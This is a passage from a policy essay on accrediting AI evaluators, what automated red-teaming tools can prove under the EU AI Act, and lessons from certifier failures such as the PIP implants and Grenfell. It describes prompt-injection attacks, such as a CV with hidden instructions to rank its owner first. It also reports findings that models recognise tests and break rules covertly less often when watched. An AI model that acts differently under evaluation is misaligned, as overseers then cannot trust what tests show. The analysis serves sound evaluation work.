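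Developers choose the firm that evaluates them, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually under contracts that outsiders never see. Public reports sometimes don't name the evaluator. A small evaluator that refuses such a contract on its own may lose the job to another. An accreditor could refuse to accept evaluators that sign these contracts, which would put all evaluators in a stronger position to ask for better terms.

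The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Without agreed methods, an accreditor can't confirm that an evaluator tests for biological risk correctly. But it can still check whether the evaluator owns shares in the developer, protects dangerous information, employs people who have evaluated models before, and keeps the right to tell the public when a company has removed evidence. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum shows that many evaluators already agree on much of this.

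It would make sense to start with those checks and leave the choice of tests to the evaluator for now. Endorsements for particular risks could follow as methods settle, with yearly renewal, as in Singapore, so that a bad rule doesn't last long. A free application and short paperwork would reduce large firms' advantage. The main danger is that customers would take this limited accreditation as proof that an evaluator can find dangerous abilities in a model.

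## Can automated red-teaming products substantiate a compliance claim?

Automated red-teaming products can support the claim that a provider attacked its AI system in certain ways and fixed the faults it found. With a good deal of human checking, they can also support a claim about how often those attacks succeed. They can't show that a system complies with the AI Act, although some vendors' advertising suggests they can.

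Companies will want to use automated red-teaming products anyway, because software is cheaper than an outside evaluator and qualified evaluators are scarce. Suppose a company sells an assistant that interviews job applicants by chat and ranks them. Hiring is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 a new assistant of this kind will need a conformity assessment, which the company can do itself. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A red-teaming product can send the assistant thousands of hostile messages overnight and report the results under headings from the Act.

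### From attack to report

The product's attack generator writes adversarial inputs. For the hiring assistant, these might include a message from an applicant who wants to see a rival's file, or a CV with hidden instructions to rank its owner first. The product sends these inputs to the target, the system under test, and records the replies. An automated judge then labels each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. The product calculates the attack success rate and sorts the findings under the headings of a law or a security framework.

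Promptfoo, a widely used open-source tool, lists 157 plugins in its *Red Team Plugins*, each of which generates attacks on a particular weakness. According to its *Preventing False Positives*, a language model, gpt-5 by default, decides whether each reply passes. The model bases its decision partly on the user's description of what the application should and shouldn't do.

Other judges follow simple rules, such as counting an attack as successful unless the reply contains a phrase like "I can't help with that". Some score each reply, and someone has to choose the cut-off. In the red-teaming tool from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, a score of 0.3 or more counts as a breach by default. A reply that scores 0.35 would pass if the user raised the cut-off to 0.4.

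### Four claims of increasing strength

The company might want to make any of these claims:

- "We tested the assistant."
- "We found these faults and fixed them."
- "Fewer than x% of attacks succeed."
- "The assistant complies with Article 15."

To support the claim that it tested the assistant, the company needs only a record of which tests it ran, when, with which settings and on which version.

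The claim about faults takes more work to support but depends little on the judge. Anyone can read the conversation in which the assistant revealed a rival's file and see that the fault is real, and can reject false alarms the same way. The company then has to repeat the attack, with variations, on the repaired version, because a filter may block only the original wording. Promptfoo helps by letting users compare a system's outputs before and after a change, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

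OpenAI, which announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, describes red teaming in its developer documentation as a way to help uncover unsafe behaviour before release. Automated red-teaming products suit that modest purpose well. A claim about a system's failure rate is much harder to support because it also covers faults that nobody found.

### What a thousand clean attempts show

If the company runs 1,000 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack independently has a probability p of succeeding, the probability that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability equals 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large. The upper bound after 1,000 failed attacks is therefore about 0.3%. To claim a success rate below 0.01% with the same confidence, the company would need about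 30,000 attacks, all of them failures.

Even a 0.3% failure rate can matter, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone who claims a failure rate therefore has to state what it counts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that some published rates count single attempts, while others count a goal as reached if any of several attempts succeeds. Comparing these two kinds of rate is like comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

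The 3/n rule also assumes independent attempts, which attack generators rarely produce. Suppose the 1,000 attacks are 50 ideas, each in 20 wordings, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The company then has evidence from only 50 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 6%. Most cases will fall between these two figures, and the report won't show where unless it groups related attacks.

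Large numbers in advertisements deserve the same caution. TELUS Digital's *AI red teaming evidence your auditors can trust* says that version 15.1 of its Fortify product tests 56,925 attack combinations, up from 6,944. Part of the increase comes from letting any deceptive instruction combine with any harmful objective. This is a sensible way to search for faults, but thousands of the combinations share an instruction or an objective, so they amount to far fewer than 56,925 independent attempts.

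### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The judge also makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successful, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it labels as failed. If the company knows both, it can estimate the true success rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

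Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 3% of the replies. The formula gives 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%, which means about 11 of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The judge caught 10 of them and also flagged 20 of the 989 harmless replies, so two thirds of the reported successes were false alarms. If the judge flags 2%, the estimate is zero, because a judge with this specificity would flag about 20 replies in 1,000 even if every attack had failed.

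By the same logic, the company should be suspicious if this judge flags nothing in 1,000 replies. The judge is evidently behaving differently than it did when its specificity was measured, and it may be missing real successes too. If its sensitivity on these replies is only 0.5, the upper bound after 1,000 clean attempts doubles to 0.6%.

To measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of replies, and a small sample adds a lot of uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.98 were measured on 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, the 95% interval around the estimate of 1.1% runs from zero to about 4%. With 2,000 harmless replies, it runs from zero to about 2.7%. Labelling more harmful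 replies would barely narrow the interval, because when attacks rarely succeed, false alarms affect the estimate more than missed attacks do.

The labelled replies also have to resemble the ones in the test. If the judge's specificity on the hiring assistant is 0.97 instead of 0.98, an observed rate of 3% implies a true rate of zero. If it is 0.99, the same 3% implies a true rate of 2.2%. Lee and colleagues' method allows the share of successful attacks to differ between the two samples, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a mismatch causes larger errors in the estimate when the judge is weaker, and that using one set of error rates for two different models can distort the comparison between them.

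A company with a small test can avoid the formula by having people read the replies. Suppose they read all 30 flagged replies and confirm 10 successes, then read 300 of the other 970 at random and find none. By the 3/n rule, the judge may have missed successes in up to 1% of the unflagged replies, or about 10. So between 10 and about 20 of the 1,000 attacks succeeded. The reading takes one person a few days, and the result is easier to defend than one based on error rates from another system.

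### How reliable are the judges?

Judges can be much worse than the one in this example. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested Garak, a popular open-source scanner, on three language models. Two judges labeled each of about 23,000 replies, across 25 categories of attack. One was Garak's own judge for the category, which usually follows fixed rules, and the other was a language model. Since both labeled the same replies, any difference in the labels came from the judges.

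The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In the category for misleading claims, they disagreed on 97%. Erez and colleagues then had a second language model judge the replies in those 22 categories. Its verdicts matched those of Garak's judges on 72% of the replies and the first language model's on 89%. The researchers estimate that the choice of judge can move a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction.

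The accuracy figures of 72% and 89% are approximate, because the referee disagreed with a human on 7% of 200 replies, and that human was the paper's first author. But the disagreement between the two judges doesn't depend on the referee, and it is enough to show that a success rate means little unless the judge is named. Replacing all of Garak's judges with the more accurate language model added just $5.25 to the cost of a scan, and replacing only 17 of them worked slightly better.

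This experiment compared judges inside one scanner. Two competing products would also use different attacks, so their results could easily differ more. Even two versions of the same product can give very different results. TELUS Digital reports that Fortify 15.1 finds about nine times as many critical faults as the previous version on the same systems.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges' verdicts with people's. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with five common methods and used one automated judge to flag harmful replies. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a balanced selection of the replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. Sometimes nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer, so adding more judges doesn't reliably solve the problem.

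These results apply to difficult cases, because people labelled only replies that the first judge had flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The study also can't measure how many harmful replies the first judge missed. But a company's reported success rate depends on these flagged replies. Repeating an attack makes a false alarm more likely. A judge with a specificity of 0.98 has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies to the same request. In one comparison in the study, the attack with the highest reported success rate made thousands of attempts, and it had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

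The models and judges in the study were no longer the newest when the paper came out, and newer ones may do better. Each company therefore has to measure its own judge on its own system instead of relying on a study's figure, whether favorable or unfavorable.

### Attacks that the tool doesn't make

All these calculations apply only to the kinds of attack in the test, and a vendor's attack library is not a random sample of what dishonest job applicants will try. A clean run in English shows little about attacks in Polish, and a run that uses only chat messages shows nothing about instructions hidden in a CV. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate needs a threat model, which defines what counts as success, which goals attackers have and what resources they can use. Without one, the company can't say what the rate measures.

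A defence can perform much worse against attacks adapted to it than it did in earlier tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, examined 12 published defences against attacks on language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The earlier tests may have been accurate for the attacks they used, but real attackers also adapt to the defences they face.

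It is unclear whether people or software make better attackers. Mulla and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people in 30 online hacking challenges, where automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The participants chose their own methods, so the gap may exist because the more skilled ones preferred automation. Li and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found that human testers who spread an attack over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of single-message automated attacks below 10%. Software is better at trying many variations, and people seem better at adjusting to an unfamiliar defence, so a company that can afford both should use both.

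A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Human participants scored 0.92. In a separate 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that recognising a test sometimes changes behaviour. Models broke rules covertly less often when they believed they were being evaluated.

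Running more tests won't correct this, because the model can recognise the ten-thousandth test as easily as the first. The company can make its tests look more like ordinary conversations and compare the results with records of real use. Those records are available only after release, which is one reason the Act requires providers to keep monitoring their systems.

### Two vendors' claims and their own documentation

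In the Promptfoo blog post *Leveraging Promptfoo for EU AI Act Compliance*, Sauter writes that customers can use the tool to test against the Act's "cybersecurity, accuracy, and robustness controls", which are the subjects of Article 15. But Promptfoo's technical page, *EU AI Act*, has no set of tests for Article 15. It groups its tests under the prohibited practices in Article 5 and the high-risk uses in Annex III.

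The tests under these headings often have little to do with the legal requirement. For hiring tools, Promptfoo suggests testing for impersonation, leaks of personal data and excessive reliance on the system's answers. It lists no test for discrimination, the best-known risk of such tools. For biometric identification, it suggests three tests for privacy and leaks of personal data. None of them measures recognition errors, so a face recognition system could pass them all and still confuse one person with another.

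The page also wrongly lists the identification of people in recorded footage as a practice that Article 5 prohibits. The Act treats it as high-risk and sets conditions for it. According to the page's timetable, the requirements for Annex III systems apply 24 months after the Act came into force, which was correct until lawmakers postponed them in July 2026. The same amendments added new prohibited practices, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A customer who relies on such a mapping has to check its date as well as its content.

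Promptfoo offers a configuration for "complete EU AI Act compliance testing", but the text directly below lists duties that testing doesn't cover, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* says that grading "can be subjective" and that the main cause of false alarms is a vague description of the application. Users can also change a verdict by hand. They need to be able to correct mistakes, but an assessor should ask for a list of the changes and the reasons for them.

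TELUS Digital makes a bolder claim, offering "boardroom ready proof of AI safety" on its page about Fortify 15.1. Figures on the same page show how much a result depends on the tool. The share of generated attacks that passed the company's check for following the intended tactic rose from 40.8% in the previous version to 76.4% in this one, so almost a quarter still fail the check. If a badly executed attack doesn't succeed, the result reveals little about the target's defences.

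The page also says that findings are about twice as reproducible as before, without giving the earlier rate. The increase could be from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. An engineer would find either improvement useful, but an auditor needs to know the actual rate. Fortify sorts its findings under three well-known security and risk frameworks, not under the articles of the AI Act, so the company would still have to explain how each finding relates to Article 15.

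Both products can still be worth buying. Promptfoo publishes enough detail for outsiders to notice these problems, and a version of Fortify that finds nine times as many critical faults is probably a better testing tool. But that improvement makes it harder to treat a clean report from either version as proof of safety.

### Compliance checkers and COMPL-AI

Some products assess compliance from a questionnaire, a conversation or a set of documents, without attacking the AI system. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these products, chosen from 45 they had inspected in September 2025. They tested eight questionnaire-based checkers on six imaginary cases, including software that screens CVs, and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

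Ten of the 12 checkers covered the rules on which systems are prohibited or high-risk, but only four covered Article 15. A questionnaire can establish in a few questions that a system screens CVs, but not whether it resists attacks. No checker visibly tested whether a user's answers were complete and consistent. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report expressed uncertainty, with words such as "may" or "likely". Some of this caution is justified, but the reports often didn't identify which missing fact would settle the question.

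One chat-based checker classified the same system as prohibited when the checker ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The user was right in that case, but an objection to a correct answer might also change it. Tao and colleagues conclude that the checkers are useful for early orientation but that relying on them could create a "false sense of compliance".

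Their sample also includes COMPL-AI, which tests language models directly. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the Act's principles into technical requirements, matched them with existing benchmarks and ran these on 12 models. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) counts about 27 benchmarks and reports that no model complied fully. Smaller models generally did badly on robustness and safety, and almost all models had trouble with fairness.

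The scores are useful for comparing models, but they can't show whether a model complies. The researchers found nothing they could measure for some parts of the Act, including human oversight. They also call many of the benchmarks for subjects like privacy simplistic and brittle. And they combined the requirements for high-risk systems with those for general-purpose models, although many models don't have to meet both sets.

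Guldimann and colleagues say that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding. LatticeFlow AI, the company that helped develop it, is less careful. On a web page it promises to *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance*, and in February 2025 it announced results for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek under the title *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models*. The tests may well have found real weaknesses in cybersecurity and bias, but a low benchmark score is a compliance gap only if the law requires a higher one, and the Act sets no minimum scores.

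### What a laboratory would have to show

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, is a good yardstick for these products, even though a provider that assesses itself doesn't have to follow it. An accredited laboratory using such a product would have to treat it as part of a test method.

| Requirement | What it would mean for a red-teaming product |
|---|---|
| Validation | Run the product on systems with known faults and measure the judge's errors against human labels |
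| Uncertainty | Report an interval that covers the number of attacks, the similarity between them and the judge's errors |
| Reproducibility | Keep every attack, reply, verdict and setting, then repeat the run and report how much the results change |
| Version control | Record the versions of the target, attack library, judge and legal mapping, and validate again after any change that matters |

The standard allows laboratories to treat commercial software in general use as sufficiently validated, as long as they use it within its designed range. This works for a spreadsheet, which adds numbers correctly for everyone. It would be a mistake to rely on it for a popular scanner such as Promptfoo, because the scanner's accuracy depends on how well each user describes the application.

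If the judge is a commercial model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer may update or withdraw it, and the laboratory then can't repeat its test exactly. A judge that the laboratory runs on its own computers avoids this problem, though it may be less accurate. If the laboratory has to use an outside model, it can keep a fixed set of human-labelled replies and run the judge on them before every test. A sudden change in the error rates would show that the judge had changed.

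The laboratory must also have a rule for deciding whether a measurement meets the requirement. If a customer required a success rate below 2%, the laboratory might pass a system only when the whole confidence interval was below 2%. The system in the earlier example, with an estimated rate of 1.1%, would then fail because its interval reached 4%, or 2.7% with more labels. To narrow the interval, the laboratory would have to run more attacks or have people read more replies.

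### How aviation and carmaking qualify their tools

Aircraft makers have long used software to check other software, under rules for when they can trust it. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, and its companion DO-330, a maker must qualify any tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required step if nobody verifies the tool's output. The evidence required depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the aircraft software is. A tool that writes flight code needs more evidence than one that only checks it, because a faulty checker can miss an error but can't create one. Qualification applies to a stated use, so a maker can't assume it carries over to the next aircraft.

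The carmakers' standard, ISO 26262, assigns a tool confidence level from 1 to 3, based on whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely somebody is to notice. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. At the higher levels, the carmaker has to justify its trust in the tool, for example by validating it or assessing how its developer built it.

A red-teaming product can fail to detect an error. If the hiring company files the report without reading any replies, nobody is likely to notice the failure, and the product would belong at level 3. If people read every flagged reply and a good sample of the others, and a separate team also attacks the assistant by hand, the company could argue for a lower level. The amount of evidence the same software needs therefore depends on how much other checking the company does.

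The comparison works well for the judge, because people can label replies and count the judge's mistakes. It works less well for the attack generator. An aircraft maker can test whether a code checker finds every violation of a written rule, but nobody has a complete list of attacks on a language model. A company could qualify a generator for a narrow task, such as producing known types of hidden instruction in CVs, but not for finding every way to manipulate the assistant.

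### When the assessor uses AI

Notified bodies and laboratories will want these products too, since they are short of staff. According to *Der Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der akkreditierten Konformitätsbewertung*, a joint bulletin from UKAS and DAkkS dated March 2026, an assessor that introduces AI into its assessments must tell its national accreditation body. The assessor should describe the system, where in the assessment it will be used and how much the assessor will rely on it. The accreditation body can then decide whether to examine the change.

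In the bulletin, the British and German accreditors explain how existing standards apply to assessors that use AI, without setting new requirements. What the standards require depends on the task. An assessor that translates routine emails with AI mainly has to keep them confidential. Stricter rules apply if it translates a provider's technical documentation, because a mistake could affect the verdict. When an assessor uses AI to gather or examine evidence, it must validate the system as it would any other technical resource. It must also train its staff to notice errors and not to trust the system too much.

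Under current accreditation rules, UKAS and DAkkS do not let an assessor delegate the final review of the evidence or the decision on conformity to an AI system. A notified body could therefore use a validated automated judge to label 10,000 replies, but it could not issue a certificate automatically whenever fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded.

A person who signs whatever the software recommends would satisfy this rule only on paper. An accreditor can look for signs of this by checking how often the assessor's staff overrule the software and how long they spend on each case. If the software misjudges one reply in ten and the staff have never overruled it, they probably aren't reading the replies.

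### What the company can claim

| Claim | Report from the product alone | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested the assistant" | Enough, if it records the versions, settings and types of attack | Nothing |
| "We found these faults and fixed them" | Enough to identify possible faults | People who confirm the faults, and new tests of the repaired version |
| "Fewer than x% of attacks succeed" | Not enough | A defined set of attacks, human labels and a confidence interval |
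| "The assistant complies with Article 15" | Not enough | Evidence on the rest of Article 15, and a reasoned judgement that the levels are appropriate |

To support its claim about the failure rate, the company also has to measure that rate with attacks that the engineers haven't seen. If they have repaired the assistant to resist 1,000 particular attacks, running the same 1,000 again will make it look safer than it is.

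The success rate covers only part of what Article 15 requires. The article also requires accuracy in ordinary use, and the hiring assistant could resist every attack and still rank honest applicants badly. It requires protection against tampering with the training data, which a product that only sends messages to the finished system is unlikely to detect. The assistant must also perform consistently throughout its life, which a test on one night can't establish. Even with evidence on all of this, somebody has to decide what level of each is appropriate for a system that affects people's jobs.

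The company could accurately write in its technical documentation: "In January 2028 we ran 1,000 attacks of 12 kinds, in English, on version 4.2. Staff read all 30 flagged replies and 300 of the others, and confirmed 10 successful attacks. We fixed the causes and ran 1,000 new attacks of the same kinds on version 4.3." It would add the results of the second run, with an uncertainty interval, and list the kinds of attack it had not tried. An assessor could check every part of that statement, unlike a claim of "proof of AI safety".

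## What do the failures of product-safety assessors teach?

Notified bodies and accredited certifiers have assessed medical devices and building materials for decades. Courts, reporters and a public inquiry have investigated some of their worst failures. These investigations show how officially approved assessors came to certify dangerous products, and some of the causes have counterparts in the rules for AI. The investigations can't be used to estimate how often assessors fail, because nobody investigates the certificates that caused no trouble.

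### Industrial silicone in breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been filling them with low-grade industrial silicone instead of the medical kind, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) recounts. PIP became insolvent, so many patients instead sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that PIP had appointed to audit its quality system, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017).

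Under the medical devices directive of 1993, TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that approved and monitored the quality system of the implant maker PIP. Breast implants moved into the highest risk class in 2003, and from then on the notified body also had to examine the design file. It could do all of this without cutting open an implant. Module H1 combines the same two checks, and the AI Act's Annex VII resembles it.

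TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit. In that time it never inspected the company's business records or ordered a test of the implants. The design file described an approved medical gel. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to the police that his staff hid the industrial silicone and the paperwork for it before the auditors arrived. In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures, inspectors from the French medicines agency went to the factory and found the unapproved gel.

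More announced visits would hardly have helped, since PIP could prepare for each one. If each unannounced visit had a 50% chance of exposing such a fraud, three of them in ten years would have an 87.5% chance of exposing it. Eight announced visits may have almost no chance if the company removes the evidence from its factory beforehand.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that it could have detected the fraud by reviewing business records, testing products and auditing without notice, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the directive required, which led to the judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

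The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general obligation to do any of the three. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect the people who use the devices. It left national courts to decide whether those people can claim damages from the body (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

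The first part of the ruling is a problem for patients, because a body that never looks at invoices or products is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look harder. According to Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*, the ruling also created doubt about whether notified bodies still needed to carry out unannounced audits, which the European Commission had recommended since 2013.

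National courts reached different results on the same facts. The German Federal Court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, though in 2020 it accepted in another PIP case that a notified body can in principle owe damages to patients. In France, the National Law Review reports, the commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court quashed the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light, the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

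Annex VII of the AI Act leaves much the same gap. A notified body may accept the provider's own test results if it finds them convincing, and the annex provides for periodic audits without mentioning unannounced ones. A provider could cheat by submitting one version of a system and selling another. AI assessors have one advantage over TÜV Rheinland, because they can check in seconds whether two copies of a program are identical by comparing their digital fingerprints. This works less well when the system runs on the provider's own servers, since the provider then controls which version responds. An assessor could repeat part of the test through an ordinary customer account opened without telling the provider.

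The PIP case is much less informative about honest mistakes. PIP knew what was in its implants, but the developer of a hiring tool may not know that the tool treats older applicants badly. An assessor needs a better test to find that out, and a surprise visit would add little.

### A hip implant that did not exist

In 2012 undercover reporters working with the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented a large metal-on-metal artificial hip called the Changi TMH. They based it on a real hip that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reports that the reporters presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. Europe had 78 such bodies for medical devices at the time, according to a commentary on the blog Schiwago (2012).

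*Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul with an organisation that offered to certify medical products for European patients. According to Medindia's *Joint study finds EU agencies responsible for safety of medical devices*, an employee of one notified body acknowledged that the approach to certification "from one notified body to another differs". The investigation concluded that some bodies cared more about attracting business than about protecting patients.

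The reporters chose which bodies to approach, so their results can't show how many of the 78 would have approved the hip. Medindia also reports a suggestion that few devices fail to get approval. A low refusal rate is hard to interpret, because a strict body may also refuse few devices if it has manufacturers fix their products and then approves the improved versions. The better evidence is that manufacturers could compare bodies before committing to one, and that the bodies knew manufacturers could do this.

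The AI Act tries to prevent this by making the provider declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. But the declaration doesn't cover requests for quotations, so a provider could ask five bodies how many days they would need and what evidence they would want, then apply to the least demanding. Under Article 45, notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they have refused. The article doesn't mention providers that withdraw because they expect a refusal, though the current medical device regulation requires notified bodies to report those too. The EU should copy that rule into the AI Act, because a provider with a weak system will rarely wait for a formal refusal.

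In the first years, few providers will be able to shop around for an AI certificate, since there may be only one or two certification bodies. Shopping around will become a greater danger as more bodies enter the market and compete for clients.

### The repair and the queue

The Commission responded to the PIP scandal with two measures in September 2013. It recommended that notified bodies audit manufacturers without notice at least once every three years and test a recently made product during these audits. It also adopted a regulation that barred national authorities from assessing new medical-device notified bodies on their own. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made both measures part of a stricter system, although it requires an unannounced audit only once every five years.

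In a joint assessment, the national authority runs the procedure and makes the decision. Experts from the Commission and from other member states read the applicant's documents, visit its premises with the national assessors, and list the faults the applicant must correct. They then give their own opinion, and a committee of national authorities makes a recommendation. A lenient authority therefore has to defend its decision to outside experts who have seen the same evidence.

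Medical device law does not use accreditation to show that a notified body is competent, as European co-operation for Accreditation notes. The history suggests this is partly because lawmakers were worried that some countries approved weak bodies, a problem that peer evaluation of accreditors does not deal with directly. Peer evaluation examines whether Slovakia's accreditor, for example, works properly in general, while a joint assessment examines each applicant in Slovakia. Device bodies also need staff who can judge clinical evidence, which the general standards for certifiers don't cover in any detail.

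All existing bodies had to apply again under the 2017 regulation, however long they had been doing the work.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | Bodies could start applying for designation under the new regulation |
| January 2019 | The first body, BSI in Britain, received its designation |
| May 2020 | The regulation was due to apply, but lawmakers postponed it by a year because of the pandemic |
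| May 2021 | The regulation applied, with about 20 designated bodies |
| May 2024 | Original deadline for replacing most certificates issued under the old law |
| December 2027 and December 2028 | Extended deadlines, the earlier one for devices with higher risks |

The fastest applicant thus needed about 14 months, and most needed much longer. The number of bodies fell from 78 in 2012 to about 20 when the regulation began to apply, then rose to about 50 by 2025. Some bodies disappeared for reasons other than poor work. Some merged or left the market because the new requirements were too expensive, and British bodies lost their status with Brexit.

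Demand for certification rose while the number of notified bodies was falling. Certificates under the old law were about to expire, and the new regulation moved many products, including much medical software, into classes that need a notified body. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed more than 8,000 applications and the bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates, according to figures the Commission published when it proposed the extension. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024.

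The bodies had issued at most about 120 certificates a month since the regulation applied. To clear the 6,000 waiting applications by May 2024, they would have needed to issue more than 300 a month, even if nobody else had applied. Manufacturers were partly to blame for the delay, because many applied late or sent incomplete files. Lawmakers had little choice but to extend the deadline, because the alternative was a shortage of devices that hospitals rely on. In March 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, provided that they applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and met certain other conditions.

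As a result, products approved under the law that failed to stop PIP may stay on sale for up to 18 years after the scandal. The stricter entry rules probably did remove some weak assessors, but it is unclear how much safer devices have become.

The closest parallel for AI is the order of events. The EU set demanding requirements for both products and assessors, then found that it could not approve the assessors in time. It has already postponed the AI Act's requirements once, and Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, does not expect the first notified bodies to be designated for AI before early 2027. The parallel is not exact, because most providers of high-risk AI can assess themselves and will not need a notified body. But those that do need one will often make medical devices, and their notified bodies are still working through the old certificates.

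The AI Act does not provide for joint assessments. A medical device body that applies for an AI designation will at least have passed one for its existing work, but a new body for face recognition may have to convince only its national accreditor and authority. Other countries then have two weeks to object, without having seen the applicant's laboratory. A joint assessment for the first few biometric bodies would need only a handful of experts and could give national authorities a common understanding of competence. Requiring one for every AI body from the start could repeat the delays seen with medical devices.

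### Certificates and fire tests before Grenfell

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The cladding panels, Arconic's Reynobond, had thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry examined how such products had obtained their certificates and test reports, and published its final report in September 2024.

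The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certifier, stated in a 2008 certificate that the panels could be regarded as having a "Class 0" surface, a British fire rating that builders relied on. Fabricators could either rivet the panels flat or fold them into trays called cassettes, and some BBA staff knew that the choice might affect how the panels burned. The BBA never asked for test evidence on cassettes, which the builders used at Grenfell, and its certificate didn't distinguish them from riveted panels.

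The inquiry found that when the BBA certified Kingspan's K15 insulation in 2008, it had assessed "no aspect of the product's manufacture, testing or fire performance". The certificate gave K15 a Class 0 rating for which no test data existed. Until December 2013, the BBA in effect let Kingspan write the certificate's sections on fire. The first two versions told designers to consult Kingspan about using K15 on buildings over 18 metres high, so the manufacturer could approve its own product for the most dangerous use.

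The Building Research Establishment (BRE) ran the large fire tests known as BS 8414. In each test, the laboratory builds a tall section of wall with its complete cladding system and lights a fire at the bottom. BRE did not properly check that the wall matched the drawings or that the materials were the ones named in the report. In May 2014 this let Celotex, another insulation maker, add fire-resistant boards that the test report didn't mention. The test hall manager knew about the boards, and he also advised Celotex on how to do better after a failed test. BRE had never trained him in what independence required.

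A BS 8414 result applies only to the combination of materials in the test. Staff at Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which also issued certificates, wrongly believed that if a wall containing a product passed, the product was suitable for tall buildings in general. Building control officers didn't have to accept LABC's certificates, but one of the main purposes of a certificate was to get a product through their checks quickly.

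Readers could make the same mistake with AI certificates. A language model that performs safely inside a customer-service assistant is like insulation that passed a test in one particular wall. If another company connects the model to patient records or gives it control of other software, the first result is weak evidence about the new system. An assessor can reduce this risk by putting the tested configuration and its limits on the first page of the certificate and requiring the provider to repeat them in its advertising. Certificates with a narrow scope can still be useful, as the BS 8414 reports in the Grenfell case were to readers who knew what they covered.

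### The accreditor that relied on trust

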